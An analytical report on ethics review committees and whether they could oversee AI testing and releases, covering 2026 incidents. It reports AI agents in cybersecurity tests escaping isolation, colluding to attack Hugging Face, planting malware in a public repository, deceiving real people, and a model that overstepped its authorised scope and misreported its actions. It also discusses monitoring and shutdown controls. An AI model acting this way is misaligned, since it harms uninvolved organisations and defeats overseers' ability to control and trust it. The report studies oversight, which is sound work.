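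Both boards considered only whether the project was human research within their remit, so the American rule against considering long-range effects never came up. The Minnesota board did not have to decide whether researchers should send bad code to a project that hospitals and banks depend on. A committee with a wider remit would have had to consider that. It might still have approved the study, but it could have required the researchers to get permission from someone senior at Linux, as security testers normally do before they attack a client's systems.

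### Advice that nobody enforced

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. They wanted to measure how persuasive the comments were. Some accounts posed as people with painful histories, including a rape victim. For some comments, the researchers had a model guess a user's age, sex and politics from earlier posts and tailor the argument to that profile. The forum banned undisclosed AI comments, and its users did not know they were in an experiment until the moderators told them in April 2025.

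A university ethics committee had seen the plan a year earlier and considered the study exceptionally challenging. It advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules. The advice was good but not binding. According to the moderators, the researchers also switched from arguments based on general values to personalised ones without going back to the committee.

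The researchers replied that telling users would have ruined the experiment and that a person had checked every comment before it was posted. After the complaints, they decided not to publish, and the committee promised stricter reviews, including consultation with online communities before such experiments.

This case suggests that a committee can spot trouble in a plan, since its members foresaw almost exactly what people later complained about. But nobody had to show that the conditions had been met. The committee could have asked for the moderators' written permission before the first comment was posted. That request would have taken one email, and it probably would have ended the project.

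American IRBs have the legal power to suspend a study, but that does not guarantee proper follow-up. Kutz describes a 47-year-old man who died in 2002 during a trial of an antipsychotic drug in Texas, after 22 days of fever, a rapid heartbeat and kidney failure. The IRB had not made sure that participants knew about the drug's serious side effects, and the lead researcher had repeatedly left a man with no American medical licence in charge of the trial. The FDA found that the IRB had not supervised the trial adequately.

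### Projects that committees stopped or changed

The two boards that rejected the fictitious device are among the clearest successes on record, because rejection is now known to have been the right decision. Refusals of real proposals are usually confidential, but the public ones, such as the American pathogen projects and the nine German cases, show that reviewers do sometimes reject research. Researchers also change their plans after review, as several did at Stanford.

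Psychology offers a useful comparison of research before and after IRBs. In the early 1960s Stanley Milgram, at Yale, told volunteers to give another person what they thought were increasingly severe electric shocks. The shocks were fake, but many of the volunteers became very distressed. Jerry Burger's *Replicating Milgram* (2009) describes a milder version that a university IRB approved. Burger stopped at 150 volts because most of Milgram's volunteers who went past that point had continued to the end. He screened out people who might react badly, told the rest three times that they could leave and keep their payment, and had a clinical psychologist run the sessions. In his version, 70% were ready to go past 150 volts, compared with 82.5% in Milgram's.

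Burger got a useful answer with much less harm to the volunteers. It is hard to tell how much credit the board deserves, because he knew that no board would accept the original experiment and had planned most of the safeguards before applying. A committee can improve research without asking for any changes, as long as researchers know roughly what it will refuse.

### The same study before different boards

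That kind of influence depends on boards being predictable, and often they aren't. Green, Lowery and colleagues (2006) needed approval at each of 43 clinics for American veterans to run a study of medical practice. One board exempted the study from review, although it did not qualify. Ten gave it a light review, 31 required a full one, and one rejected it as too risky. Approval took a median of 286 days, and the team spent about 4,680 hours of staff time on the process.

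At least some of those boards must have been wrong, since the risks of the same study can't have varied that much between clinics, and local conditions explain part of the difference at best. Porsdam Mann and colleagues blame some of the inconsistency among IRBs on poor records, because without a searchable database of past decisions, members can't easily check how their own board handled a similar case.

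Since January 2020 the Common Rule has required most American studies that run at several sites to use a single review board. This prevents 43 clinics from giving four different answers about the same study, but the single board can still be wrong. Chinese AI committees could learn from one another if the government published anonymous summaries of the decisions on its national platform. Otherwise, each committee may have to decide on its own how much autonomy makes an AI agent dangerous.

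Boards also ask for many changes that make little difference. Burman and colleagues (2003) followed two tuberculosis studies whose consent forms a central office had already approved. Local boards made a median of 46.5 changes to each form, and about 85% of the changes affected the wording but not the meaning. The number of changes a board makes is therefore a poor measure of how well it reviews research.

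### Why prevented harm is hard to count

After half a century, American officials still can't tell how well institutional review boards (IRBs) protect people. GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023) found that neither the FDA nor the health department's Office for Human Research Protections had assessed this. The agencies inspect boards for compliance with regulations, but those inspections don't measure whether participants are safer.

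US regulators inspect few ethics boards. The United States has about 2,300 boards, run by roughly 1,800 organisations. The Office for Human Research Protections aimed to make three or four routine inspections a year, a rate at which it would need more than 400 years to visit every organisation once. The FDA averaged 133 inspections a year between 2010 and 2021. Commercial and other independent boards reviewed 48% of research on certain experimental drugs in 2021, up from 25% in 2012. But when the FDA reviewed its inspections in 2024, it found that independent boards accounted for less than 5% of those it had selected. It now plans to inspect each independent board at least once every five years.

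Even unlimited inspections would not solve the problem of measuring how much harm review prevents, because serious harm in research is rare. Suppose that one study in 1,000 would badly injure someone without review, and that review halves the risk. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, a statistician would need to compare about 47,000 reviewed studies with 47,000 unreviewed ones. Few governments would allow the unreviewed group. Comparing today's research with that of the 1960s doesn't isolate the effect of review well either, because doctors, sponsors, regulators and the law have also changed.

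The health department asked an advisory committee, SACHRP, for better measures of whether review boards work. SACHRP (2023) considered inspections, staff training and accreditation, but acknowledged that these are only proxies for effectiveness. A well-trained member, for example, can still be too busy to read an application properly. The committee recommended more money for inspections and for research on how to measure boards' effectiveness.

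Experts discussed four possible approaches at a public meeting in October 2024, but the department did not adopt any new ones. GAO nevertheless closed its recommendation because officials had consulted people as it asked. By December 2025 staff cuts were also slowing the department's work on inspections. The lack of evidence doesn't mean that IRBs fail to protect people, but it does mean there is no measured success rate in medicine that AI committees could be expected to match.

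Among other options, GAO suggested sending boards mock protocols (invented research plans). This is the most promising approach because whoever writes the plan knows its flaws and can count how many boards notice them. The 2009 investigation did this with three boards. Doing it with 300, and telling them in advance that a few applications each year would be fake, would produce a real detection rate.

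### AI tests that reached real systems

In 2026 several cybersecurity tests of AI models went wrong and affected organisations uninvolved in the tests. The models were trying to complete hacking exercises, usually by finding a hidden piece of data. Their developers had reduced the usual safeguards to measure what the models could do.

The largest incident was the attack on Hugging Face in July. OpenAI had intended its agents to work without internet access or contact with one another, but they got around both restrictions. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages and about 700 joined the attack. The agents seemed mainly to be looking for information about how OpenAI would score the exercise. Some wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task but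 took part anyway.

Many of the agents had exercises that may have been impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 exercises had never been solved by any of the company's models, and those 198 made up 93% of the exercises the agents discussed with one another.

Anthropic searched its own records after hearing about the attack and found three cases in which its models had broken into real organisations during tests built by an outside partner, Irregular (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). The models had been told they had no internet access, but a set-up error had left the connection open. In August Anthropic found a fourth case, which had gone unnoticed since January. OpenAI (2026) reported that one of its models had also attacked a real website during a test at Irregular, because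 of a similar error.

Anthropic changed its explanation of the incidents as it learned more. In July it considered them closer to an operational failure than to a fault in its models, which had apparently treated everything they found as part of a simulation. By September it had decided that this was too generous, because the models had tended to dismiss good evidence that they were on the real internet and had been reckless in pursuing their task. In the most worrying case, Claude Mythos 5 put malicious software in a public repository, and 15 real systems installed it. When researchers replayed the case with clearer signs that it was real, the model usually still took harmful action, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

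If a committee had investigated in July and accepted the company's account, it would have fixed the internet connection and paid too little attention to the model. Anthropic deserves credit for correcting itself in public, but reviewers can't count on every developer to do that.

The third set of incidents happened at the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of one exercise. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet, some of them aimed at deceiving real people. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and an OpenAI model took the other two. AISI found no evidence that they caused harm. It had deliberately given the agents internet access, so the incidents did not involve a failure of isolation.

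### What a review of the test plan would have caught

These cases need separate answers, because a reviewer would have read something different in each plan.

| Test | What the plan would have shown | What went wrong | What might have caught it beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models at Irregular | No internet access | The connection was open, and neither company knew | Checking the actual machines |
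| OpenAI's own test | Agents kept apart and offline, in an environment OpenAI had tested | The environment had flaws that nobody knew about | Longer attempts to break out of it, perhaps |
| AISI | Internet access, with no monitoring designed for the test | Staff had not updated an earlier judgement of the risk quickly enough | Reading the plan |

A committee that only read documents would have trusted the promise that the machines at Irregular were isolated, as one board trusted the claims about the fictitious device. A quick connection test on one of the machines could have found the error.

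OpenAI's case is harder because its staff had already tested the environment, and an outside inspection might have been just as reassuring. A different team might have found the flaws, but the agents had far more time and attempts than an inspector normally gets.

Of these cases, AISI's test is the one in which an ordinary ethics committee would have had the best chance of catching the problem. Its members could have asked, without any technical skill, why an agent trained to hack needed access to the whole internet. The institute had accepted the risk with earlier, weaker models, and a committee reviewing each new generation would at least have had an occasion to reconsider. It might have approved the test anyway, because such access was common practice at the time.

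Reviewers in medicine have missed equally visible dangers. In 2006 a London trial gave a new antibody, TGN1412, to six healthy men in quick succession. An ethics committee and the British drug regulator had both approved the trial plan, which included the dosing schedule. All six men suffered organ failure, though they survived. The schedule seems obviously dangerous in hindsight. An expert inquiry later recommended leaving time between volunteers in trials of such drugs, so that doctors could see a bad reaction in one before dosing the next.

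All three AI tests also lacked adequate live monitoring, which a lay member could have found by asking what would happen if the isolation failed. OpenAI already had monitors that read its models' reasoning, but did not run them on these tests. It estimates that its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic thinks live monitoring would have helped at Irregular, and AISI has since begun to introduce it. Applicants in China must submit measures to monitor and control risks, so a committee there would have good grounds to refuse a hacking test that lacked them.

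Monitoring works only if someone acts on the results. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. On 27 June a security tool raised another alert, but staff on duty let the test continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In early July OpenAI rebuilt the affected system and restarted its tests, but the people leading the response did not know about the agents' messages.

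A committee that meets monthly could not have made the decision on 27 June, because an attack by an agent needs a faster response. It could have decided beforehand who must stop a test and on what evidence. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity after the most serious alerts unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The committee could also have required its own approval before tests restarted, but this would have helped only if someone had told it about the messages.

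### Proposals to check tests in advance

Since the summer, several people have called for earlier checks, done mostly by engineers. Experts quoted in *The AI safety test is becoming a safety risk* want independent auditors to examine test environments before anyone runs a model in them. Such an audit would be more like a biology lab inspection than a conventional ethics review, and of the proposed checks, it is the most likely to have found the open connection at Irregular.

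Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out new practices for organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. Before every evaluation, they should verify that the test environment is isolated. They should also let the model look for a way out under close supervision, ideally inside a second sealed environment, and confirm that the exercise can be solved. These rules are sensible, and Anthropic is following them too, but the tester and the developer would be checking their own work, and both want the test to go ahead.

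AISI now requires staff to justify internet access instead of allowing it by default. OpenAI planned to review how it identifies risky outside tests, assesses requests for internet access and decides when to stop. Irregular is preparing guidance for the industry, according to its *Addressing Recent Incidents*.

METR's main proposal is that companies log cases of misbehaviour by their agents and have the most serious ones investigated, ideally by independent researchers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A shared record of such cases would also help reviewers of the next test, who would otherwise have to imagine for themselves what could go wrong.

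The closest proposal to an ethics committee is a forum post, *What would an IRB-like policy for AI experiments look like*. It suggests IRB-style guidance for experiments on AI systems that matter morally or strategically, though its author doesn't think approval has to be mandatory. Nobody seems to have proposed that an ordinary ethics committee approve cybersecurity tests. That is understandable because much of the work is technical, but AISI's case suggests that a few outsiders asking simple questions would have been useful.

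Companies could use mock protocols to test whoever reviews their research. An engineer could leave a harmless fault in a test environment, such as a connection to a dummy outside system, and see whether the reviewers found it before the test began. After 50 such trials with different faults, the company would know more about how well its reviewers catch a dangerous set-up than American officials know about any IRB.

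## Whether a company's own committee can stop a model

A reviewer who finds a dangerous fault still has to get the company to act on it, and managers may already have promised customers the model by a certain date. Most large AI companies have some kind of safety or ethics committee, but the name reveals little about its power. Five questions reveal more:

- Who appoints and pays the members? A company that can quietly replace a critic seldom has to overrule one.
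- Does the committee's decision bind the company? If managers may reject it, the committee only advises them.
- What information does it receive? Members can't object to a test they haven't heard of.
- Can it publish its findings? An advisory body often has no other way to put pressure on the company.
- What happens if the company bypasses it? Without a penalty, the rule depends on the goodwill of the people it restrains.

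Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals about posts on Facebook and Instagram, does unusually well on these tests. Meta funds it through an independent trust. The board publishes its rulings on individual posts, and Meta has promised to obey them. But the board can only make recommendations on general policy. In January 2025 Meta announced the end of its fact-checking programme in the United States and relaxed its rules on hateful speech, and the board later complained that the company had acted hastily. Releasing a frontier model is a major decision, like the policy changes over which Meta kept control.

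### Google, Axon and Microsoft

Google announced an external advisory council on AI on 26 March 2019. Its eight unpaid members, including a philosopher, a behavioural economist and a former diplomat, were to meet four times that year to discuss subjects such as face recognition. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition to remove one member, Kay Coles James, the president of a conservative think tank, because of her statements about transgender people and immigrants. Another member declined to serve. On 4 April Google dissolved the council before it had ever met. It said the council couldn't work as intended "in the current environment" and that it would find other ways to get outside opinions.

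The council would have failed most of the five tests even if it had survived. Google chose the members, could ignore their advice and controlled what they saw, although it planned to publish a summary of their discussions. The council would also have met only four times a year, far too rarely to follow everything Google was building. Nobody knows how the company would have treated unwelcome advice, since the council never gave any.

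DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had already tried a stronger design. In 2016 it appointed unpaid outside reviewers for its health business and gave them a budget for their own investigations and the freedom to publish. Their two annual reports included criticism of the company. In November 2018 Google announced that it would absorb the health business, and the panel came to an end, which shows that a company can end outside review by reorganizing, without a dispute with its reviewers.

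Axon, the American maker of Tasers and police body cameras, listened to its ethics board for several years. In 2019 the board advised against face recognition on body cameras, and Axon agreed. In 2022 the board voted eight to four against even a limited police trial of drones armed with Tasers. A few weeks later, after the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced a plan to develop such drones for schools. Board members had learned of the announcement shortly beforehand and begged the company to hold back.

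Axon paused the project within days, but nine members resigned anyway because they had lost faith in the company. Smith called it unfortunate that they had left before Axon could address their technical questions, and said the company would keep seeking different views. He had also described the drone as an idea, not a product. Because the members could speak publicly, bypassing them was embarrassing for Axon, but a board can carry out a threat to resign only once. In December 2025 the Associated Press reported that police in Edmonton, Canada, were testing Axon cameras with face recognition, which the old board had opposed. Axon called the test early field research, not a product launch.

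The joint safety board of Microsoft and OpenAI had more authority on paper, because its job was to approve models before the companies deployed them. In June 2024 the New York Times reported that Microsoft had tested a version of its Bing search engine in India in 2022, using an early form of GPT-4, without the board's approval. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the newspaper that the board did nothing to stop a wider launch after it found out. Microsoft at first denied that the Indian tests had used any OpenAI model. After the article appeared, it confirmed that they had used an early GPT-4 and that the board had not approved them beforehand.

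This is the most worrying of the three cases because a company skipped an approval it had agreed to seek, whereas Google's council and Axon's board could only advise. According to Keach Hagey's book *The Optimist* (2025), OpenAI's directors heard about the test from an employee, not from Sam Altman, the chief executive. There is no sign that anyone was penalized for skipping the approval.

Even full legal authority may not enable a committee to stop a model. In November 2023 OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered them jobs, and Altman returned as chief executive within five days. The directors weren't trying to block a particular model, but a committee that refused a popular release could meet the same resistance.

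In-house reviewers sometimes stop a project. Reuters reported in 2021 that Google's cloud business had turned down a project to help a financial firm decide whom to lend to, after weeks of internal discussion about bias. But a company can give up one customer's project much more easily than a flagship model.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI scrapped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a flagship model, over concerns its researchers had raised in internal tests, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal. Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the decision on 28 September.

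There is little published evidence. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations. One measured whether it stayed within the scope the user had authorised, and the other whether it reported its actions accurately. These failings are worse in combination, because a user cannot correct an agent that oversteps if it hides what it did.

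Jain also described a trade-off between keeping a model within its task and keeping it from giving up lazily whenever it meets an obstacle (quoted in Kobie, 2026, *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*). Engineers can measure how often a model oversteps or gives up. But deciding how much overstepping to accept in return for a more persistent assistant is the kind of value judgement that supporters of ethics committees want people outside the company to help make.

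OpenAI has not said publicly who made the final decision. Jain explained it to the press but did not necessarily make it. The Safety Advisory Group may well have recommended against the release, but OpenAI's leadership could have overruled it. The public evidence therefore suggests that management used its own judgement, informed by internal tests, rather than following a binding committee decision. The decision would count as committee review if a body with the power to overrule management had examined the evidence and voted.

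The decision still deserves credit. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) points out that it came the day before OpenAI's annual developer event and that some users promised to switch to Anthropic. Jackson agrees with the choice but thinks it is negligent to let any private company make it, because every developer has a financial reason to sell its best model. Fazl Barez, an Oxford researcher quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, also welcomed the decision and wanted a way to find out how such decisions are made. Andrea Baronchelli, a professor at City St George's, University of London, compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail, but added that the published information did not show how likely the model was to cause harm.

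OpenAI stopped a release but continued the line of research. It said it would build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. That may be what a good review should achieve, if the later model is safer. But the decision delayed OpenAI by weeks, so it is weaker evidence of whether the company would give up a model for a year if safety required it.

It is also unclear how strict the standard was. GPT-6.1's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, was the first OpenAI model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity, and the company released it on 3 September with extra protections. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), it was better than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at respecting security limits. But it was harder to monitor, because its written reasoning was less likely to include incriminating information. On the day that OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1,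 Britain's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. An independent committee could have asked whether GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale, met the standard that GPT-6.1 had just failed.

Management can also change the standard a committee applies. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This is partly reasonable, since one developer's caution does less good if everyone can use a competitor's dangerous model. But if the standard falls when a competitor behaves badly, the committee will be least able to stop a model when the company is under heavy commercial pressure to release it.

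### A faster way to stop

OpenAI's ability to halt a model in practice has improved since the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides a model's life into research, internal use and external release. According to *OpenAI Sets Out Three-Stage Safety Measures for AI in Development* (2026), from the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun, a model must pass a safety review before each new stage. The Safety Advisory Group may check these decisions but is not required to.

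OpenAI has built a system for research, which it calls a Control Room, that cuts off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. It acts on the systems that run the model, so it works even if a researcher forgot to put a stop function in a program. If the Control Room fails, the output of frontier models in research stops too.

An incident in September shows why a fast off switch isn't enough. On 20 September, an agent in training found a flaw in the system that translates internet names into addresses and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but the work continued for about two and a half hours after that. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated and added two separate blocks. The shutdown mechanism can now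 stop a model in under a minute, so most of the delay comes from the people who have to decide whether to use it.

As with the July break-in, a committee's best chance to intervene would have been at the restart. On 28 August, after setting stricter security requirements, OpenAI resumed the large training run it had paused. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* goes further and argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. That would give a committee something specific to accept or reject, but the requirement would restrain the company only if the people who accepted the documents didn't also run the project.

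OpenAI has given its advisory group a stronger role in deciding whether to disclose incidents. Any employee can propose disclosure, and the group decides if people disagree. This is better than leaving the choice to the team that caused the incident. But the group consists of OpenAI's own leaders, and Jackson criticises the company for apparently taking weeks to tell Australian officials that its agents had accessed government medical data.

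### Who decides at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

The three companies give senior insiders most of the power, although two have added a body that is somewhat independent of management. The table describes the arrangements in the companies' policies and public statements. Some of the names date from 2023 to 2025, and OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

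| Body | Members | Power over a model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | OpenAI leaders from several departments | Recommends safeguards, which leadership may reject |
| The OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee | Directors of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, chaired by Zico Kolter, a computer science professor | Oversees safety decisions and can require the company to halt a release |
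| Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan, both co-founders | Decide whether to go ahead when a model nears a danger threshold |
| Anthropic's board and Long-Term Benefit Trust | Directors, a majority of whom the trust can choose, and the trustees themselves | Receive the decision and the evidence before the company goes ahead |
| Google DeepMind's safety councils | Senior staff, under leaders including Shane Legg, a co-founder, and Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer | Review models and the company's response when a model reaches a dangerous capability level |

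None of these committees has lay members, as an ordinary ethics committee does. Their great advantage is that their members are better informed. A co-founder who works on the models every day can ask for any test result and will probably understand it, while a volunteer who sees only the documents provided may not know what is missing. The disadvantage is that many of these insiders own shares in the company or lead teams whose success depends on the release.

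OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee looks the strongest on paper. When the company restructured in October 2025, it agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that the committee could stop a release even if the model met the company's own thresholds. The attorneys general therefore have an interest in whether OpenAI respects the committee. Kolter also sat on the foundation's board but not on the company's. However, there is no public case of the committee using its power to stop a release. Part-time directors also depend on staff to tell them what is happening, as OpenAI's earlier directors did over the test in India.

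Anthropic's trust can influence who runs the company, but it doesn't approve individual models. If Amodei and Kaplan made a reckless decision, the directors would have to intervene or take the drastic step of replacing the chief executive. OpenAI's board removed its chief executive in 2023, but he soon returned. Managers have also held models back themselves, as when Anthropic offered Claude Mythos only to approved organisations. That decision and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra are evidence that the managers were careful, but careful managers may not always be in charge.

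Outside advice can make these bodies better informed without making them more independent. In December 2025 OpenAI announced a Frontier Risk Council of experienced cyber defenders, which Coulton (2025, *OpenAI*) describes as an advisory group. Its members may well spot a weakness the company's staff have missed, but they couldn't hold back the model if the company decided to accept that weakness.

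### Committees inside Chinese AI companies

Some of China's large AI companies had ethics committees before the 2023 Measures. SenseTime set one up in January 2020 with both outside and in-house members. Alibaba announced a technology ethics committee in 2022 and appointed outside experts to advise it, and its affiliate Ant Group has a similar arrangement. Much less is public about who reviews AI projects at Tencent and Baidu. None of the five companies seems to have published a case in which its committee refused a named model.

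An outside adviser, such as a professor, can warn a committee about a project but has no vote, so the committee can approve the project anyway. The outside members that Chinese law now requires do have a vote, but the company chooses them and can pick people who seldom disagree with it.

The legal mandate strengthens a committee against its own company by making its refusals binding, a protection that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group lacks. The threat of punishment for favouritism also helps nervous employees on the committee resist a manager who wants a quick approval. But the company pays for the committee's work and still employs its in-house members, and the committee does not have to publish its decisions.

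The expert panel re-examines only approved projects, so it can correct a committee that was too lenient but can't help one that wants to refuse a project while managers press it to approve. Members of that committee would benefit more from a right to take their case directly to the regulator.

The panel also gives the state a role in the decision, and local governments may have money at stake. Beijing's municipal AI fund, for example, has invested in Zhipu, a leading model developer based in the city. A Beijing panel reviewing a Zhipu model would answer to a government that gains if the model succeeds.

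For some risks this dependence may do little harm. Chinese officials have strong reasons to prevent a cyberattack on Chinese banks or a model that nobody can control, and a government panel could be stricter than a company about both. The dependence is a bigger problem when the state is the customer or the likely misuser. In October 2019 the US government put SenseTime on a trade blacklist, accusing it of helping to repress Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. SenseTime rejected the accusation and set up its ethics committee three months later. In December 2020 journalists and the research group IPVM revealed that Alibaba's cloud business had developed face recognition that could pick out Uyghurs. Alibaba said that it was dismayed, that no customer had used the feature and that it had removed ethnic labels from its products.

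The 2026 AI Measures direct committees to consider discrimination, so a committee today would have grounds to reject such a tool. But if the police had ordered it, rejecting it would mean refusing the state that registers the committee and can punish its members.

American companies face government pressure too. In early 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop its limits on using its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic objected publicly and went to court. A Chinese company would take a much greater risk by doing either, and its ethics committee would be very unlikely to resist pressure that the company itself would not. Anthropic's refusal came from its management, so it is little evidence that American committees can resist such pressure either. China's government could make its panels more credible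 by publishing a case in which one of them stopped a project that a ministry wanted.
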